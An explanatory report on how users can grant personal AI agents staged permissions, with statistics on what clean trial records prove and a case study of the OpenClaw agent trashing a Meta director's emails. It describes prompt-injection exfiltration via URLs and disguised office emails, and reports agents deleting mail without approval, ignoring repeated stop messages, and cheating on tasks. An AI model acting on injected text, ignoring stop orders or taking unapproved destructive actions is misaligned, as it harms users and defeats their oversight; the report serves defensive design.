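# Staged Permissions for Personal AI Agents

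## What a user can allow an agent to do, and what a trial can show

A personal AI agent is software built on a language model that acts for one person through that person's accounts, files and devices. It can sort mail, arrange meetings, fill in forms and pay for things. Its user decides what it may do and when it must ask first, often by trying it out. For example, a user might connect an agent to a mailbox and let it draft replies for a week. The agent writes ten good drafts, and the user sends them unchanged. A setting lets the agent send replies by itself, and the user has to decide whether those ten drafts justify turning it on.

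In the autumn of 2026 this choice reached a mass public. Meta released its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September, and the app went to the top of Apple's free chart, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026). OpenAI launched a competitor, Dots, the same month, and on 2 December opened it to a cheaper subscription tier, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported. Both can reach a user's emails, logins and calendar, as Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, noted. The pull towards the switch is easy to understand, since an agent that asks about everything saves little time. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, expect that people will eventually turn off any control that interrupts them at every consequential step. (Their company, Pheo, makes software that checks agents' actions before they run.)

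### Access and autonomy

Access is the data and tools an agent can reach, and autonomy is how far it acts without asking its user. A user can raise either one without changing the other. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which uses "agency" for the ability to act through tools, gives the example of an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching. That agent has hardly any access but a great deal of autonomy. An agent with many tools that stops for feedback before it acts is the opposite case. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the same separation in a scheme for authorising agents' actions, where an agent may have permission to take part in an action but not to complete it alone.

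Five stages, each a setting of access and autonomy together, cover most of what a user meets in practice.

| Stage | Email | Calendar | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Summarises the morning's mail | Points out clashes next week | Totals last month's card spending |
| Draft-only | Writes a reply, which the user sends | Suggests a time, and the user creates the invitation | Fills in a transfer, which the user submits |
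| Confirm-each | Sends a reply once the user approves it | Sends an invitation once the user approves it | Pays once the user approves the basket and the price |
| Act within limits | Answers scheduling questions from known contacts and asks about the rest | Moves internal meetings within working hours | Pays named suppliers up to a set sum |
| Act unattended | Answers whatever arrives | Accepts, declines and rearranges | Chooses what to buy and pays for it |

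Draft-only and confirm-each look alike on the screen, but in the first the user presses "send" in the mail program, while in the second the agent sends after the user clicks "approve". Confirm-each and acting within limits differ in when the user decides. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by software agents, provides for both. In its direct mode, the user sees the exact checkout and approves it. In its autonomous mode, the user approves a set of constraints beforehand, and the agent later assembles a purchase and signs it with its own key. The merchant must then use ordinary deterministic code to check the purchase against the constraints that apply to it, so the limit does not depend on the agent's behaviour.

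Many limits are weaker than that. Gmail has an access level for viewing messages only, but the level that lets an app manage drafts also lets it send. Only the agent's own software, therefore, enforces a draft-only limit. For the user with the ten good drafts, the switch to sending may not change the agent's access at all, because the agent may have been able to send since the first day.

An agent can be at different stages for different tasks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found that most operate across a range of autonomy levels. A user might let an agent answer questions about meeting times on its own but let it do no more than read bank statements.

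Feng and colleagues describe autonomy from the user's side, as five roles:

- An *operator* plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A *collaborator* shares the planning with the agent, works alongside it and can take over at any point.
- A *consultant* gives preferences and direction while the agent leads.
- An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a signature on a consequential action.
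- An *observer* can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing more.

The approver's role takes in both confirm-each and acting within limits, so the roles and the stages do not line up exactly.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A very capable agent can stop and consult the user before every action, and a mediocre one can run alone on a simple, narrow task. To show the separation, they keep the model, the tools and the request the same across all five user roles. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms as the user browses. When the user is an observer, the agent works alone and returns a finished report.

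A good trial is evidence of what an agent can do, but the decision to grant it permission also depends on what happens when the agent is wrong and who is accountable. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for organisations, ties the autonomy an agent may have to the accountability the organisation will accept. With a personal agent, much of that accountability falls on the user, for example when the agent sends an email in the user's name.

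### How a read-only agent can leak data

Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting mail or making unwanted purchases, but an attacker could still use the agent to steal private data. According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, this requires an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to content the attacker controls, and has some way to send information out. A mailbox meets the first two conditions, because it holds private data and anyone can send mail to it.

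An agent can leak private data even if all it can do is open web pages. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an attack in which a message tells the agent to load a page on the attacker's site and add a private detail, such as the user's email address, to the end of the URL. When the agent requests the page, the attacker's server logs the full URL, including the private detail. The user may never notice, because the page can load in the background as an image or a link preview. To prevent this, OpenAI lets its agents load a URL automatically only if an independent web crawler has already found that exact URL in public. Otherwise, the agent looks for a different source or the user sees a warning. OpenAI adds that this protects only against leaks through the URL itself and does not make a page's content trustworthy.

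Such an attack is a case of prompt injection, a term Willison coined. The attacker puts text in a page, message or file to make an agent follow someone else's instructions. This can work because a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of text, and cannot reliably distinguish which part has authority over it.

Models have become better at ignoring crude prompt injections, and attackers now write messages that resemble ordinary office email. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email about a company restructuring, with pleasantries and action items, which tells the reader's assistant that it has full authorisation to retrieve and process employee profiles. Such messages are hard to filter because detecting them is about as hard as detecting a lie. OpenAI concludes that designers should limit the damage an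 agent can do even when an attack succeeds. Willison more bluntly advises people who assemble their own tools never to combine all three ingredients. Both recommendations restrict the agent's access. Instructions to be careful and a run of good summaries do not provide the same protection.

### What a record of trials consists of

Someone has to decide which actions a set of ten drafts is evidence about. An action class is a group of actions with similar consequences, for which the user keeps one record. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used four classes that people without a software background could recognise: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Participants who set standing rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Taneja and Weber used 33 much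 narrower classes and a separate record for each class on each resource, so good conduct in one record does not count toward another.

Evidence accumulates quickly for broad classes of actions, but these classes group unlike actions together. A reply confirming lunch and a reply to an opposing lawyer both count as sending. Narrow classes avoid this problem, but gathering enough evidence for each one may take months. No division into classes handles combinations of actions well. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable in isolation and still complete a sequence that the user ruled out. An agent might copy salary figures into a shared note and later invite a client to the note. The user allows each action, but together they give the client access to the salaries.

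The failure rate is the long-run share of actions in a class that the user would call wrong or harmful. A trial only samples those actions, so the rate may be well above zero even if ten runs produce no failures. What counts as a failure also depends on the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for a traveller who books through a specialist agency, and too permissive for someone who never wants to share a passport. Because users differ in this way, another person's good experience with the same agent is weaker evidence than it looks.

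How much a failure matters depends partly on reversibility, meaning whether the user can put things back as they were. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, require three conditions for a true undo:

- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- The user can restore that state without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

An agent can reverse archiving a newsletter, but it can't reverse sending an email by deleting the stored copy, because the recipient may have read it. Restoring an old version of a shared document can also erase what a colleague has added since. Some mistakes can be compensated for without restoring the original state, as when a shop refunds a mistaken order, but *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts completed financial settlements among the actions that nobody can restore. Whether an action is reversible also doesn't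 determine how much harm it can do. A misjudged thank-you note is irreversible but does little harm, and a mistake that someone later corrects can do serious harm in the meantime.

The remaining term, catch rate, is the share of bad actions that a reviewer, human or automatic, stops. In Yan's study, each participant supervised 18 actions from a simulated day, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. A participant who blocked five of those seven would have a catch rate of about 71%.

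With a failure rate *p* and a catch rate *c*, the share of actions that go wrong and take effect is *p*(1 − *c*). If one draft in twenty is bad and the user stops four out of five bad drafts, one message in a hundred goes out wrong. If the user then lets the agent send messages without review, the figure rises to one in twenty, even though the agent has not changed.

The catch rate also affects the record, since users can log only the failures they notice. Their share is *pc*, which is smaller than *p*. Someone who skims ten drafts may log ten successes even though one draft was bad. Users may well skim. Michael and Roesner note that users often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them, and Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of the approver's role.

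### What ten ordinary messages test

A trial might test whether the agent can do the task, whether it understands what this user wants, or whether it stays safe when it encounters something unusual or hostile. Ordinary trial runs test some of these much more thoroughly than others.

The ten drafts are direct evidence that the agent can follow a thread, get the dates right and write a civil answer. Feng and colleagues propose a more systematic trial, in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and then with increasing help from a user, until it reaches a pass mark. The result is the least user involvement with which the agent succeeds. A user at the settings page has less evidence, since ten clean approvals are compatible with a failure rate of about one in four, as Taneja and Weber calculate. Sending also involves more than drafting, because an agent that sends by itself has to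 decide which messages deserve an answer, when to answer and whom to copy in. If the user made those choices throughout the trial, it doesn't show how well the agent would make them.

A trial only partly tests whether an agent follows the user's wishes. If the user sends ten drafts unchanged, that shows the tone and content suited those ten occasions, but not whether the agent would respect preferences that never came up, such as never mentioning one client to another or leaving a certain relative's emails until the weekend. Feng and colleagues suggest that agents which consult their users may need a "training period" before they are fully useful. Because the agent learns from the same runs that test it, the early results come from an agent that has since changed.

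A trial with ordinary email barely tests whether an agent is safe under attack. If ten colleagues wrote ten ordinary emails, none of them tried to hijack the agent, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do if somebody did. A thousand more friendly messages would hardly help. Researchers therefore create hostile cases on purpose. AgentDojo, a set of test tasks that Yan adapted, includes instructions from an outside attacker who wants the agent to do something extra, while Yan's own simulation has the agent overstep without any attacker. A user could borrow the method by sending the mailbox a message with a harmless instruction buried in it and watching what the agent does. A failure would be informative, but a pass would show only that the agent resisted one wording, and an attacker can try many others.

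## Ten clean approvals: how much a short record proves

Some software lets an agent take a kind of action without asking once the user has approved ten actions of that kind and rejected none. Taneja and Weber argue that ten is far too few and describe an alternative they call a trust ledger. Their company sells the software that contains the ledger, and they did not compare it with any competing product. That software still ships with a threshold of ten, so their criticism applies to it too.

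The ledger keeps a separate count for each class of action on each resource. The software holds a proposed action until a person approves or rejects it. An approval adds one to the count, and a rejection resets it to zero. When the count reaches a threshold N, the agent may perform that class of action on that resource unattended. It may never do so for 13 of the 33 classes, including reading credentials. Taneja and Weber propose calculating N from the failure rate the user will tolerate.

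### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent fails at a rate *e*, and each action is independent of the others. The chance that it completes N actions without a failure is (1 − *e*)^N. An agent that fails 10% of the time gets through ten actions cleanly about 35% of the time, so a user who has seen ten clean runs can't dismiss that rate. An agent that fails 40% of the time does so less than 1% of the time, and the user can reasonably dismiss that one. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance drops to 5%:

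(1 − *e*)^N = 0.05, so *e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

After ten clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 25.9%. At any higher failure rate, all ten runs would be clean less than one time in twenty.

| Clean runs, no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

The bound is roughly 3/N for all but the shortest records, so halving it takes about twice as many runs. A user who will tolerate an error rate of *e* can solve the same equation for the number of runs needed, N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *e*), rounded up.

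| Tolerated failure rate | Clean runs needed | Classes for which Taneja and Weber suggest it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Documentation, tests, reading files |
| 5% | 59 | Ordinary shell commands, screen interaction |
| 2% | 149 | Business logic, software dependencies, merging code |
| 0.5% | 598 | None (an example of a stricter tolerance) |

A flat threshold of ten clean runs provides between a third and a fifteenth of the evidence needed for the first three rows. The tolerances are proposals, and a user could choose different ones or a confidence level other than 95%. At 80% confidence, ten clean runs lower the bound to 14.9%, which may be enough for actions that are easy to undo.

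A single failure weakens a record a good deal. If one run in 20 fails, the upper bound is the rate at which a user would see at most one failure only 5% of the time:

(1 − *e*)^20 + 20*e*(1 − *e*)^19 = 0.05

The solution is about 21.6%, compared with 13.9% for 20 clean runs. A user who tolerates 10% would now need 46 runs in total with no further failures, up from 29 before the failure.

### The chance that the next action fails

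The 25.9% figure is the highest failure rate consistent with the record, not the probability that the eleventh action will fail. The true rate may be close to zero. To estimate the probability that the next action fails, the user also needs a prior, which is a starting belief about the failure rate. The uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, the chance that the next action fails after *n* clean runs is 1/(*n* + 2), so after ten clean runs it is 1/12, or about 8.3%.

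Under the same prior, after ten clean runs, the chance that the next *m* actions are all clean is 11/(11 + *m*). This is one half for the next 11 actions, about 10% for the next 100 and about 1% for the next 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the equivalent result for software that runs continuously. A program that has run for some time without failing has a 50:50 chance of running for as long again, if the observer knows nothing else about it. The paper was about aircraft and railway control, where designers may want a program to run for a billion hours between failures, and someone who relied on testing alone would first have to watch it run for that long.

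Taneja and Weber object that ten clean trials could come from a flawless agent or from one with a 25% failure rate. They don't claim that the eleventh action will probably go wrong, and an 8.3% chance of failure may not sound alarming.

### Starting again after a failure

The figures so far assume a test of fixed length that the agent takes once. The ledger works differently, because a rejection only sends the count back to zero and the agent can try again. Taneja and Weber treat this as a cost. For an agent that fails at a rate *e*, with *q* = 1 − *e*, the expected number of approval requests before N clean ones in a row is

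(1 − *q*^N) / (*e* × *q*^N)

The paper's calculations give 202 requests for the 10% tolerance, 392 for 5% and 965 for 2%. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent installing add-ons asked about ordinary shell commands 2.7 times per installation. At that rate, 392 requests would take about 143 installations.

Resetting the counter after each failure also weakens the test, which is a more serious problem than the number of requests needed. The 202 requests are for an agent whose failure rate is exactly 10%, which the threshold of 29 is supposed to keep out about 95% of the time. It does so in a single attempt, because such an agent completes 29 actions without a failure only 4.7% of the time. But when the counter resets, the agent can keep trying, and after 15 attempts it is more likely than not to have passed. Any agent that sometimes succeeds will eventually produce a run of N successes,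 so the 95% guarantee no longer holds. With a threshold of ten, even an agent that fails a quarter of the time would earn promotion after 67 requests on average.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes the same flaw in a plan for testing the emergency shutdown software of a nuclear reactor. The software had to handle about 4,600 simulated emergencies without a failure. If it failed, the engineers would fix the fault and repeat the test. This plan ignored the failure, which was evidence that the software might be poor. Littlewood and Wright pointed out that software of any quality would pass eventually, even if nobody fixed anything. The regulator considered the plan cautious because it also gave the software no credit for its successes before the failure.

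They proposed counting every run and every failure from the beginning. For a user who tolerates a 10% failure rate, the agent needs 29 runs with no failures, 46 with one, or 61 with two. If it fails on its fifth run, it needs 41 more clean runs, whereas resetting the count would require 29. If it fails on its 25th, it needs 21 more. Resetting therefore requires too few runs after an early failure and too many after a late one.

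Littlewood and Wright preferred an even stricter rule, based on the chance of getting through a given number of future uses without a failure. For the reactor software, they required about 99% confidence that it would handle the next 46 emergencies without failing. This took 4,602 runs if there were no failures, 9,229 runs in total if there was one, and 13,855 if there were two. After a failure, however late it comes, the software needs more than another 4,602 clean runs.

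Their calculations assume that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. A repair may well help, but they thought it unsafe to assume so, and admitted that a bad repair could make the software much worse. A user who rewrites an agent's instructions after a bad draft faces the same uncertainty.

### A test that can end in refusal

Even if the user keeps all the failures on record, repeatedly checking the total gives a borderline agent several chances to pass. A sequential test, a method that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, accounts for the repeated checks. The user picks one failure rate that would be acceptable and one that would not, then after each run compares how well the two rates fit the results so far.

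Take 2% as good and 10% as bad, and allow a 5% chance of error in each direction. The user starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every run:

- A clean run multiplies the score by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, because a good agent is slightly more likely to produce one.
- A failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2, because a bad agent is five times as likely to produce one.
- At a score of 19 (0.95/0.05), the user promotes the agent.
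- At 1/19, the user stops the trial and refuses.

About 35 clean runs are enough for promotion, and each failure along the way adds about 19 to the number needed. Two failures in the first five runs lead to refusal, as do three in the first 25.

The resetting counter with a threshold of 29 promotes an agent that fails 2% of the time after about 40 requests on average, while the sequential test takes about 50. But the counter eventually promotes even an agent that fails 10% of the time, and the sequential test promotes such an agent only about one time in twenty. With the sequential test, an agent that fails about 5% of the time has a roughly even chance of promotion, so a user who would mind that rate should lower the failure rate the test treats as bad and accept a longer trial.

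*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts Wald's test to detect whether an AI agent has become worse after a change to its model, tools or instructions. The test can return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail. In experiments with five models and three kinds of task, it needed 78% fewer trials than a test of fixed length. Bhardwaj also warns that a provider may update the underlying model without telling anyone. A user who promoted an agent in March may therefore have a different agent in April, which makes the March record weaker evidence.

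### Borrowing evidence from the provider

Few people will review 35 payments before they let an agent pay for something. The provider may have tested thousands, and a user can include those tests through the prior. A convenient prior is a Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), where *a* acts like a count of failures and *b* like a count of clean runs. The expected failure rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*). After a trial, the user adds the new failures to *a* and the new clean runs to *b*.

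Suppose a provider reports 20 failures in 1,000 test actions, a rate of 2%. A user who trusts this completely could start from Beta(20, 980). A user who thinks the tests only partly resemble their work could keep the 2% rate but give it the weight of 50 actions, as Beta(1, 49). For comparison, the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1).

| Starting belief | Expected failure rate after ten clean runs | Expected failure rate after three failures in ten |
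|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 8.3% | 33% |
| Provider's tests, weight of 50 runs, Beta(1, 49) | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Provider's tests, full weight, Beta(20, 980) | 2.0% | 2.3% |

At full weight, ten personal runs barely change the expected failure rate. That is correct if the provider's tests match the user's work, since ten results should not count for much against a thousand. Three failures in ten should worry the user, yet the last column shows that they raise the expected rate only from 2.0% to 2.3%. If the true rate were 2%, three or more failures would occur in fewer than one in a thousand sets of ten runs. A user who sees that many should conclude that the provider's figure does not describe this mailbox, and drop the prior.

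There can be other reasons to distrust such a prior before the trial begins. The provider may have tested an older model, used tidy sample inboxes, or counted as correct a reply that this user would never send. Littlewood and Strigini argued that, for software in general, evidence from other products or sites helps only if the new case belongs to the same population, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software products are. They also noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. An average over all of a provider's users is weak evidence of how well an agent will work for someone whose email is mostly legal correspondence.

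A user's belief may also be too vague to specify a whole distribution. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method for this case, now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The user states only what they can defend, and the calculation uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among those that fit these statements.

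For example, a user might be 75% confident before the trial that the agent fails at most 1% of the time, and have no view about the rest. The user wants to know whether the rate is below 10%. The least favourable prior puts the 75% at exactly 1% and the remaining 25% just above 10%, where a bad agent is hardest to expose. After *n* clean runs, the user's confidence is

0.75 × 0.99^*n* / (0.75 × 0.99^*n* + 0.25 × 0.90^*n*)

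Ten clean runs raise a user's confidence from 75% to 89%, and it takes 20 to reach 95%. A user who starts at 50% reaches only 72% after ten runs and needs 31 to reach 95%. Much of the final confidence therefore comes from the user's initial belief.

Cautious assumptions can add many more clean runs when the reliability requirement is stricter. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, revisited the reactor example, which requires 4,602 clean runs under a uniform prior. They kept only the probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rates, and took the worst case consistent with those probabilities. The required number of clean runs rose to 46,861. Both calculations use the same three probabilities, so the increase comes entirely from dropping the uniform prior's assumption about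 how probability is spread within each range.

### Trials that resemble each other

All of these calculations, apart from the choice of prior, treat the runs as independent, but ten replies to the same colleague about the same meeting are not independent. If the ten fall into five pairs, and the runs in each pair always succeed or fail together, the record contains only five independent trials and the upper bound rises from 25.9% to 45%. If all ten always succeed or fail together, they amount to one trial and rule out almost nothing. Taneja and Weber accept that their thresholds are minimums for this reason. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that ignoring even a very slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence.

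More runs of the same kind may not help. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models an assessor who has some doubt about whether test results are independent. As clean results accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises at first and then begins to fall. Excellent software would produce a very long clean record, but so would tests that are too easy or a checker who doesn't notice failures. Past a certain point, each clean result is stronger evidence for these explanations than for the software being good enough. Confidence doesn't fall if the assessor thinks the software may be free of faults, but nobody should think that of a language model.

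In the same model, a record with a few isolated failures can eventually justify more confidence than a spotless one. A failure followed by a success shows that one result does not determine all the others. When a user reviews an agent's drafts, a rejection also shows that mistakes can happen on this kind of task and that the user can notice one. A hundred approvals with two rejections may be better evidence than a hundred approvals with none, if the user paid little attention when approving the spotless set.

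### From one action to many

A correct bound on the failure rate per action can still mislead a user about a month of use. Suppose a user has seen 598 clean runs and accepts a failure rate of 0.5%. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 unattended actions will fail five times on average, and the chance of at least one failure is 99.3%. For a 95% chance of no failure in those 1,000 actions, the rate would have to be about 0.005%, which would take about 58,400 clean runs to show. Taneja and Weber advise users to start with the number of failures they could accept over a period and work back to a threshold.

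Promoting several classes at once also raises the overall risk of a mistake, because each decision has its own 5% risk of error. Taneja and Weber calculate that someone with 100 separate counts should expect about five wrong promotions and has a 99.4% chance of at least one. This worst case assumes that the agent's true failure rate is at the limit in all 100. With the four broad classes in Yan's study (spending, sending, deleting and reading), the same worst case gives a 19% chance of at least one wrong promotion. To bring the overall risk back to 5%, the user could allow each class a 1.25% risk. If the user tolerates a 5% failure rate, each class would then need 86 clean runs instead of 59.

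Counting each step of a long task separately doesn't give a user more evidence about how often the whole task will fail. Booking a trip might take 20 steps, any of which could spoil the result, so an agent that fails on 2% of steps will get about a third of its trips wrong. Ten clean bookings contain 200 clean steps, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.5% per step. Over 20 steps, that compounds to 25.9% per booking, the same bound we get from counting ten clean bookings.

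Some harms require several steps to succeed in sequence, as when an attacker must get an agent to open a file, copy something from it and send the copy out. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of dangerous capabilities in which the bad outcome is completing the whole sequence. In its example, an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record gives 97.5% confidence that the risk of completion is at most 1% over as many as 169 single-step attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same 40 results give that assurance for only ten. An attacker who can write to a mailbox every day, and whose earlier messages stay in the agent's memory, is closer to the case where progress carries over. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely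 to complete a step in real use than in the test, which the test can't confirm.

### The reviewer's part in the record

The ledger counts actions that a person approved, so it shows how the agent and its reviewer did together. Promotion removes the reviewer, so the user needs to know how often the agent would fail without review. Taneja and Weber call this mismatch a more serious problem than correlation and say they know of no way to solve it from the ledger alone.

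If an agent fails at rate *p* and the user catches a share *c* of the failures, the user rejects only a share *pc* of the actions. The 25.9% bound from ten approvals in a row therefore applies to *pc*, and the user has to divide it by *c* to get a bound on *p*. A reviewer who catches 80% of failures can rule out only failure rates above 32%, and one who catches half can rule out only those above 52%. For a reviewer who catches a quarter, the result is more than 100%, so the record rules out nothing. It also rules out nothing if the user approves everything unread, because any agent would then get ten clean approvals.

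A perfect reviewer would avoid this distortion by rejecting every failure. The reset would still discard those rejections and leave only the last unbroken run of approvals. Users can also help the agent without rejecting anything, for example by correcting a name before they approve a draft or by handling awkward messages themselves. In both cases, the count goes up for work that the agent did not do alone.

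A better record would keep every rejection and count each correction as a failure. The user could also pick some approved actions at random a few days later and read them slowly. If two out of 20 turn out to be wrong, the user learns that the agent makes mistakes and that the quick review misses some of them.

### When review stops being worth its cost

The thresholds so far depend on a tolerated failure rate, which the user has had to pick. Comparing the cost of review with the losses it prevents gives a way to calculate it. Let *L* be the average loss from a failure and *k* the cost of reviewing one action. Without review, the expected loss per action is *pL*. With review it is *p*(1 − *c*)*L*, plus the cost *k*. Review is therefore worth its cost only while

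*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

Suppose a review takes 30 seconds and the user values an hour at $30, so *k* is $0.25. The reviewer catches 80% of failures. If 2% of the agent's ordinary emails go wrong and the average failure does $5 of harm, review prevents a loss of $0.08 per email and isn't worth the time. If 1% of its payments go wrong and each failure does $400 of harm, review prevents a loss of $3.20 per payment and is well worth the time, even though payments go wrong half as often as emails.

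The break-even failure rate is *k*/(*cL*), and the zero-failure bound gives the number of clean runs needed to show that the agent fails less often than that.

| Action | Loss from a failure | Break-even failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archiving a newsletter | $1 | 31% | 8 |
| Sending an ordinary email | $5 | 6.3% | 47 |
| Making a payment of up to $20 | $20 | 1.6% | 191 |
| Making a payment of up to $400 | $400 | 0.08% | about 3,800 |

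On these assumptions, ten clean runs justify dropping review only where a failure costs no more than about $1.20. This limit is cautious because it uses the upper bound on the failure rate. A user who cares only about the average result can instead use the expected failure rate, which is 8.3% after ten clean runs with the uniform prior. The limit then rises to $3.75. Neither limit is suitable for a loss the user could not recover from, because an average does not show how bad the worst case would be.

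Following the rule can also be a mistake when the reviewer is tired. As the catch rate falls, review prevents less harm, so the calculation eventually favours dropping it, even though the agent is no safer. The user can often do better by lowering *L*. A $20 cap on unattended payments, which the user can set on the first day, reduces the clean runs needed from about 3,800 to 191.

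## An inbox deleted after successful trials

In February 2026, an AI agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, although she had told it to wait for her approval. The same workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox.

The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that people run on their own computers and connect to their mail, calendars and messaging apps. Yue's copy ran on a Mac mini and took instructions over WhatsApp, according to Landymore in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reported that the agent had already been archiving old mail from other accounts. Yue then asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

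Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and described the screenshot she shared. The agent searched the inbox and then turned to what it called the "nuclear option", trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She sent "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

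Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the agent's message afterwards mentioned hundreds of emails. The keep list and the cut-off date are more consistent with hundreds of emails than with the whole inbox. Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover many of them.

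Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success on what she called her toy inbox had made her overconfident. She said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, an automatic summary of the earlier conversation, and that the summary left out her instruction. She was not sure this fully explained what happened. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, but might have missed one.

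The agent's own account is poor evidence of whether Yue's instruction was in its context during the deletions. When she asked whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. That seems to contradict her explanation, but her question had put the instruction back in its context.

### How a long inbox can erase an instruction

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For an email agent, the window has to hold the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the text of every message it opens. On Yue's account, the failure would have gone like this:

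1. The agent receives the request to suggest deletions and wait for approval.
2. It reads email after email, and the window fills up.
3. The software has a model summarise the older part of the conversation and keeps the most recent messages as they are.
4. The summary replaces the older text. It mentions the inbox clean-up but leaves out the instruction to wait.
5. The agent continues with the clean-up, and nothing in its window now tells it to ask first.

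According to its documentation, *Compaction*, the current version of OpenClaw starts compaction by the time the window is 75% full. If the history is too long even for the summariser, the user's older messages get a quarter of the available space, and the software carries a shortened copy of the active request through repeated compactions. When the required facts do not fit, it uses a fallback that the documentation calls "deliberately lossy", and pending requests may drop out. Yue's version may have worked differently.

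Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an open-weight model that could list, read and delete emails. They instructed it to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told to. The software compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted message such as "continue" then prompted the agent to go on, but did not authorise any deletion.

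| Condition | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary omitted the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. The agent deleted mail in 37% of the sessions where the rule was missing and 8% of those where it remained. This supports Yue's explanation but cannot confirm what happened on her computer. In the third row, the agent sometimes deleted mail even when it had just been reminded of the rule, so reminders are not a reliable safeguard.

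Compaction also loses more when the conversation is longer. In one set of tool-using conversations, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept about 90% of such rules at 10,000 tokens and far fewer at 100,000. Emphatic wording helped only a little, and none of the four phrasings they compared on those conversations kept the rule more than 38% of the time.

Stronger models lose rules too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that the summarizing model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without knowing what it must not do. In a separate test, an agent had to rebuild a program under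 three rules against cheating. The first summary lost about one rule on average and the tenth about two. Models varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 lost about half a rule per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex lost nearly all three.

Lost rules do not explain every violation, because agents in the same test began to cheat before the first compaction. Rules may also weaken as a conversation grows, even without compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) attributes the decline to compaction deleting safety rules, but it cites work by Gamage that found the same decline and attributed it to the model paying less attention to each instruction as the text grows. A trial on a small inbox would be too short for either problem to appear.

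### Instructions and enforced permissions

Yue's request to wait was part of the text the model read, alongside the emails, so it worked only if it remained in that text and the model followed it. A permission enforced by other software applies even if the request is lost or the model ignores it.

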